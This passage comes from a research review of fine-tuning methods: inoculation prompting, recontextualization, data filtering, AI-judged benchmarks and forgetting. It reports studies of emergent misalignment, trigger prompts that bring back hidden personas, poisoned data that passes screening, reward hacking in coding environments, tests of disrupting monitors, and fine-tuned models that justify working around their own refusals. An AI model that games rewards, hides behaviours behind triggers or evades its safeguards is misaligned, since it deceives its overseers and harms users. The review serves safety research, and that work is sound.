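Harmless prompts, as well as the inoculation prompt itself, can trigger misalignment after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious assistant. This prevented misalignment when there was no system prompt, but with some system prompts, up to 31% of the answers were misaligned. Even asking the model to be truth-seeking or honest could cause misaligned answers. The harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

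A second experiment used a dataset containing 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, all written in a distinctive format. After ordinary SFT, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The team then added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts, which reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the test prompt included the instruction, the rate was close to 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona. With a different inoculation prompt, only wording very close to that prompt triggered the persona, so the risk varies a great deal between instructions.

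Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if the activity it produces inside the network is similar to that produced by the training prompt. Similarity of wording was a less complete guide, so a developer can't find the triggers just by looking for similar text.

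The result also depends on which model wrote the answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Under that prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With self-written training answers, prompts similar or opposite in meaning to the inoculation prompt had no effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

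Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt after training on another model's ordinary answers. The rate was 3.1% when the data included that model's reasoning, which often includes an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer. It was 6.3% when the team generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, so part of the drop had another cause, possibly the format.

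Two methods from 2026 are meant to stop the triggers from working. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes stratified inoculation, which leaves the request out of a few clean examples and adds it to the rest of the data. The clean examples are 5% of the data, repeated until they make up 25% of training. They appear under varied prompts, including some that forbid the bad behaviour. In the toy model, they would push b back down. Across six setups, the method reduced unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts and kept more of the wanted behaviour than plain inoculation did.

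Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. They first train only the token's own parameters, until the model treats it as a name for the bad behaviour. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt and delete it before release. On a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports, a Qwen model trained with stratified inoculation gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when prompted with the English request or a close variant. When the model was trained with the new token instead, the rate was 0.1%. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. It also hides the behaviour without deleting it, and in two of the three models an attacker with access to the weights could search for a prompt that partly restored it.

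A learned token doesn't always confine misalignment to prompts that contain the token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained with a special quarantine token inside ordinary sentences. Prompts that resembled those sentences raised misalignment even without the token.

### Reinforcement learning and recontextualization

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack their rewards in the company's coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account of the study, telling the model during training that hacking was allowed reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%. The researchers included the same instruction when the model generated its answers and when it trained on them, but not in the tests. They suggest that pretraining links reward hacking with misalignment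 and that the instruction interrupts this link. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

In an experiment much closer to hindsight relabelling, Anthropic also took finished attempts, rewrote the prompts to permit hacking and ran SFT on the result. The trained models were still misaligned, especially when they acted as agents. This suggests that an instruction added afterwards may not work as well as one that was in the prompt when the model wrote its answer. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with two other models, misalignment under trigger prompts was greater when the model had assigned the training answers a lower probability, which fits the explanation based on surprise.

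The same distinction may explain why findings differ on how specific the instruction must be. Anthropic found that general permission to hack was enough in reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues got their best SFT results with instructions that described the exact hack. Mallen suggests in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that on-policy training explains the difference. A hack that the model itself writes under a general instruction is already fairly likely given that instruction, but if the hack comes from another source, its details may be unlikely unless the instruction describes them.

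Golechha and colleagues could not clearly reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. Their models learned to hack, but the hacking did not consistently lead to broad misalignment. They also trained Olmo-7B six times with different instructions about hacking. It learned to hack fastest when the prompt asked for hacks, and runs with inoculation prompts showed the highest misalignment on two tests, disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague. This is weak evidence against the method because each instruction had only one run and there was little misalignment to prevent. Wong and colleagues (2026), whom Africa and Holmes cite, found that inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

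Asking for hacks during reinforcement learning has an obvious cost, since the model may try more of them. Recontextualization, a method that Ariana Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by using different prompts for writing and for training:

1. The model answers a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, such as a coding task with an instruction not to write code for the visible test alone.
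2. The developer replaces that instruction with one that permits the behaviour.
3. The model trains on its original answer under the new instruction.

Recontextualization relabels good answers as well as bad ones, and the new instruction describes what the user would tolerate rather than what the answer achieved. Most of the answers should be good, so the model learns to behave well even when it has permission not to. If an answer does hack the test, the new instruction makes the hack expected, as in inoculation.

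### What does screening the data miss?

An answer's content alone doesn't determine what a model learns from it. A filter meant to delete bad answers would score the insecure and educational datasets identically if it read only the answers, though only the insecure dataset caused broad misalignment in the standard tests. The filter would also need to judge whether each answer suited the request.

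Tan and colleagues' dataset of unpopular tastes is even harder to screen. An answer that praises out-of-tune recorder solos is harmless and doesn't conflict with the question. Yet training on such answers caused misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not.

Filtering can also leave a model with little to learn from if most examples combine a useful skill with a bad habit. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested what happens when a classifier mis-sorts such data. Treating bad examples as clean greatly increased unwanted behaviour, but inoculating clean examples by mistake made little difference. Inoculating is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

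The effects of any remaining bad examples may be hard to detect in the finished model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat data. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt told it to fill in a code template. After SFT on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless examples, 0.41% of answers to prompts with the template were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

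In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful. Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as the data, using prompts that resemble the training examples. If they don't know which examples were bad, they are unlikely to choose the right prompts.

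## Are the resulting models safer, or only preferred by judges?

Most developers of these methods measured task accuracy or judges' preferences, and few tested whether their models refuse harmful requests. This matters because, in experiments with ordinary SFT, harmless demonstrations often weaken refusals. In one experiment, a model gave more harmful answers even as its scores for preference and truthfulness rose.

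Supervised training can erase other abilities too. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is who wrote the answers, how much data there is or how fast the model learns. This matters for methods that train a model on its own relabelled answers.

### What the judged benchmarks measure

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench use AI judges because paying people to compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and Arena-Hard has 500, and both report a win rate against a fixed reference model. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and its scores are out of 10.

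AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds little. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction for this in AlpacaEval. It fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from which model is being tested, the difference in length between the answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. For example, if a model's quality lowers its log odds of winning by 0.4 and its longer answers raise them by 0.6, its raw win rate is 55% but its length-controlled win rate is 40%. The correction doesn't remove other biases, such as a judge's preference for its own style.

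None of the three benchmarks was designed to test refusals or honesty. A judge that sees only the answers can also miss false claims that are stated confidently. Similarly, the simulated customers in the shopping experiment were satisfied with a chatbot that misled them.

### What each method was tested on

The table lists what each method's developers tested. A dash means their main experiments did not include that test. "Under attack" refers to prompts chosen to defeat a model's safeguards or bring back a bad behaviour.

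| Method | Task accuracy | Judged preference | Harmlessness | Honesty | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) | Maths, code, facts | – | – | – | – |
| Importance-weighted SFT | Maths, science | – | – | – | – |
| Anchored SFT | Maths, medicine, code | – | – | – | – |
| Proximal SFT | Maths, science | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench | – | TruthfulQA | – |
| Reward-learning fine-tuning | Maths, knowledge | Reward model | – | TruthfulQA | – |
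| Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) | Tools, science, medicine | – | – | TruthfulQA | – |
| Hindsight Instruction Relabeling | Reasoning | – | – | – | – |
| Instruction backtranslation | Knowledge | GPT-4 | 30 sensitive prompts | – | – |
| Chain of Hindsight | Language tests | Human raters | Human raters | – | – |
| ALT | – | GPT-4 | Toxicity | – | – |
| Hindsight Supervised Learning, AgentHER | Agent tasks | – | – | – | – |
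| Learning from users' next messages | Instruction following | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | – | – | – |
| Inoculation prompting | Maths, code | Persuasiveness | Harmful requests, broad misalignment | Sycophancy | Trigger prompts |

TruthfulQA is a weak test of honesty. It measures whether a model gives true answers to questions about common misconceptions. A model could do well on it and still flatter users or hide its mistakes.

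### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the test on eight newer chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned 138 versions, each on 1,600 examples. Of the five datasets they used, three (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contain varied instructions with helpful answers, and the other two contain school maths problems and medical exam questions.

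In 84 of the 138 versions, the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives this percentage for four of the models. Most runs trained only a small set of added weights.

| Model | Before | After instruction data | After maths or medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 0.7 | 53.5–84.4 | Not tested |
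| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained | 3.1 | 40.6–70.8 | Not tested |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |

The type of data doesn't fully determine the result. Maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in a fifth model, OLMo-2-13B. Repeating a run with a different random seed also changed compliance by up to 26 points, so a developer can't rely on one safe run as evidence that a dataset is safe.

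General instruction data may make models less safe because of the reward it implies. Nearly every request in such a dataset gets a helpful answer, so the demonstrations favour complying and never favour refusing. Maths problems also always get an answer, but they look much less like the harmful requests in the test. Instruction backtranslation produces general instruction data, which is the riskier type.

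Qi and colleagues had suggested that the model might lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between the two groups shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusals had weakened, and to 87% where they had not. The fine-tuned models still encoded whether a request was harmful, but they refused harmful requests less often. A probe only detects information in the activations, so it can't establish that the smaller gap caused the extra compliance.

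*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take spoken input. Fine-tuning on harmless audio chosen for its similarity to harmful content raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87%. The models still detected harmful content after they stopped refusing it.

Maths data can weaken safety more consistently when the solutions include long reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained three pretrained models on about 20,000 maths problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B. They kept Qwen's reasoning in one version of the data and only the final worked solutions in the other. Harmful requests succeeded much more often after training with the reasoning, but only slightly more often after training on the final solutions alone.

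The models often generated justifications for complying, such as that the request was for educational purposes. A rule-based check found such justifications in 6% of responses before training, 31% after training without the reasoning and 67% after training with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the reasoning data taught a general habit of working around obstacles, including the model's own refusals.

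The usual measures, by contrast, improved. With the reasoning data, Qwen3-14B's average score from a reward model on AlpacaEval's instructions rose from 0.53 to 1.42, and its accuracy at spotting invented information on HaluEval rose from 54.7% to 72.8%. A developer who looked only at these scores would have concluded that the model was better aligned.

### Proximal SFT

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* limits how quickly a token's probability can rise. Let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability in a recent copy of the model. The method maximises

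average of min(ρ, 1 + ε)

over the demonstrated tokens, with ε = 0.28 in the maths experiments. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 28%, its gradient is zero until the method refreshes the copy, which it did every eight steps. Just after a refresh, ρ is 1 and the gradient equals SFT's. Unlike DFT, the method therefore does not neglect unlikely tokens, but it raises them in stages. Going from a probability of 0.001 to 0.9 takes about 28 refreshes.

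The developers trained two chat models on maths problems with long reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests and scores on TruthfulQA and IFEval, which tests instruction following. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: maths | TruthfulQA | IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B: maths | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 55.1 | 78.1 |
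| SFT | 48.0 | 63.1 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 67.1 | 33.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 | 61.3 | 55.4 | 34.5 | 67.0 | 34.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 67.2 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 68.7 | 69.8 |
| Proximal SFT after a short SFT phase | 48.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 68.6 | 33.1 |

Models trained with proximal SFT scored about one point lower in maths but kept most of their ability to follow instructions. They lost that ability when a short phase of ordinary SFT came first. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary SFT, because the developers chose each saved model by its maths score alone.

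For their experiments on human values, the developers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, then ran DPO on the preference pairs:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench, first and second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 17.9 | 7.64, 5.71 |
| Proximal SFT | 11.8 | 11.4 | 6.83, 4.86 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.0 | 26.5 | 7.91, 6.00 |
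| Proximal SFT, then DPO | 23.3 | 36.4 | 8.51, 6.95 |

On its own, Proximal SFT did worse than SFT, but it was a better starting point for DPO. Its developers attribute this to SFT concentrating so much probability on the demonstrated answers that DPO has little left to adjust. Long answers don't explain the gain, since the best model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.1%, below its length-controlled rate. But these scores don't show whether the model became more honest or less harmful.

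### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had one round of SFT and gave it either more SFT or reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. The success rate fell from 11.5% to 3.4% with SFT and rose to 15.0% with reinforcement learning. In a navigation task that used compass directions in training and left and right in the test, the share of correct steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with SFT and rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning.

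Every training example used the same rule, so a model could reach a low SFT loss without using it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes many of SFT's reported failures to this kind of restricted data and finds that ordinary SFT can match reinforcement learning when the data are suitable. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also examines the data as a cause and tests whether filtering them narrows the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning. Relabelling should help because it pairs answers with different instructions, so using the instructions helps the model lower its loss. However, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling has only two instructions, while agent methods can write a new one for every run.

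The amount of data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning typically trains on several answers to each question, while SFT trains on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. With one correct answer per question, SFT generalised worse than reinforcement learning. It came close when given the same number of correct answers as reinforcement learning, about 39,000, and generalised equally well when the team added about 98,000 wrong ones.

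Training on answers from a version of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning worked better than training on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of the two worked best. Formatting may explain part of the gap between the two sources. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so it was probably not giving its answers in the expected form.

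Ren and colleagues found that training can also be too short. After one pass through the long-reasoning data, their 14-billion-parameter model was better at maths but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had also improved at science, programming and instruction following, but the extra training did not prevent the loss of safety.

### What makes a model forget?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured what models lose while they learn something new. They trained chat models on one task at a time and tested them on the others, on advanced mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points:

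| New task | Gain with SFT | Average loss elsewhere | Gain with GRPO | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

In most cases, GRPO forgot little even without its KL penalty, so Chen and colleagues credit its use of fresh, on-policy answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reach the same conclusion and offer a reason. Suppose a task accepts any even digit, and a model answers 4 in 50% of cases, 8 in 30% and 3 in 20%. If it trains on its own correct answers, it ends up answering 4 in 62.5% of cases and 8 in 37.5%, with a KL divergence of 0.22 from the old model. Training it to copy an annotator who always writes 8 would also make every answer correct, but the divergence would be 1.20. Shenfeld and colleagues prove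 that filtering a model's own answers always gives the policy closest to the old model among those that make no mistakes.

In their experiments, divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition model and 71% in language models. SFT on the model's own fresh, correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. The relationship between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

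In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute the importance of on-policy data. They repeated Chen and colleagues' general-knowledge experiment with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. SFT then matched GRPO's gain with almost no forgetting, although it still trained on another model's answers. In a tool-use task, similar changes lowered SFT's score on the new task by one point but reduced its losses elsewhere by nine points.

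They also compared SFT with SDFT, which trains on the model's own answers. Their nine tests of earlier abilities include refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives changes in percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, with settings chosen for the best balance of learning and retention:

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss elsewhere |
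|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Law exams | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT's advantage is much smaller here than in its developers' own comparison and is clear only for law, though SDFT tolerated a wider range of settings. When the team chose SFT's settings for the science score alone, that score rose by another 2.2 points, but the loss elsewhere grew by 7.1 points.

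Most of the loss occurred on tests where the model writes a free answer, including both safety tests. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as TruthfulQA changed less, so a developer who uses only those tests could miss a drop in refusals. Developers can check safety without running all nine tests, since using only three (general knowledge, maths and refusals) led to the same choice of settings.

### What this means for a model's own relabelled answers

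The case for on-policy data supports some relabelling methods more than others. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling and Hindsight Supervised Learning keep collecting new attempts from the model they are training. AgentHER trained its models on runs by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Chain of Hindsight and instruction backtranslation use answers that the model being trained did not write. These last three methods have to rely on a low learning rate or some other safeguard against forgetting.

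Training a model on its own answers can still cause forgetting if the answers are old. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when they trained a model on correct answers it had written before training began. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. A developer who collects failed runs once and relabels them all is closer to training on the old answers.

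Relabelling also makes an answer less on-policy, because the model wrote it for a different prompt. For example, a model might write "9" with a probability of 0.40 when asked for a correct answer, but only 0.05 when asked for a wrong one. Relabelling "9" as a wrong answer then raises the size of the SFT gradient on its logit from 0.60 to 0.95, the same as for an equally unlikely answer from someone else. The experiments on forgetting kept the original prompts, so they don't show how much of the protection remains after relabelling. In Hou and colleagues' work, wrong answers improved SFT with no change to the instructions, so relabelling may not be necessary.

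The order of training may matter too. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changes a model's weights far more than reinforcement learning, and suggests that running SFT second overwrites what the model learned from reinforcement learning. This explanation is uncertain, because Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* that the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly. Still, a developer who trains on relabelled data after safety training has good reason to retest the model's refusals.

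A fine-tuning method that perfectly preserved a model's original behaviour would keep its faults as well as its refusals. Ministral-8B, for example, complied with 24% of harmful requests before Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it, and such a method would have left that rate unchanged.
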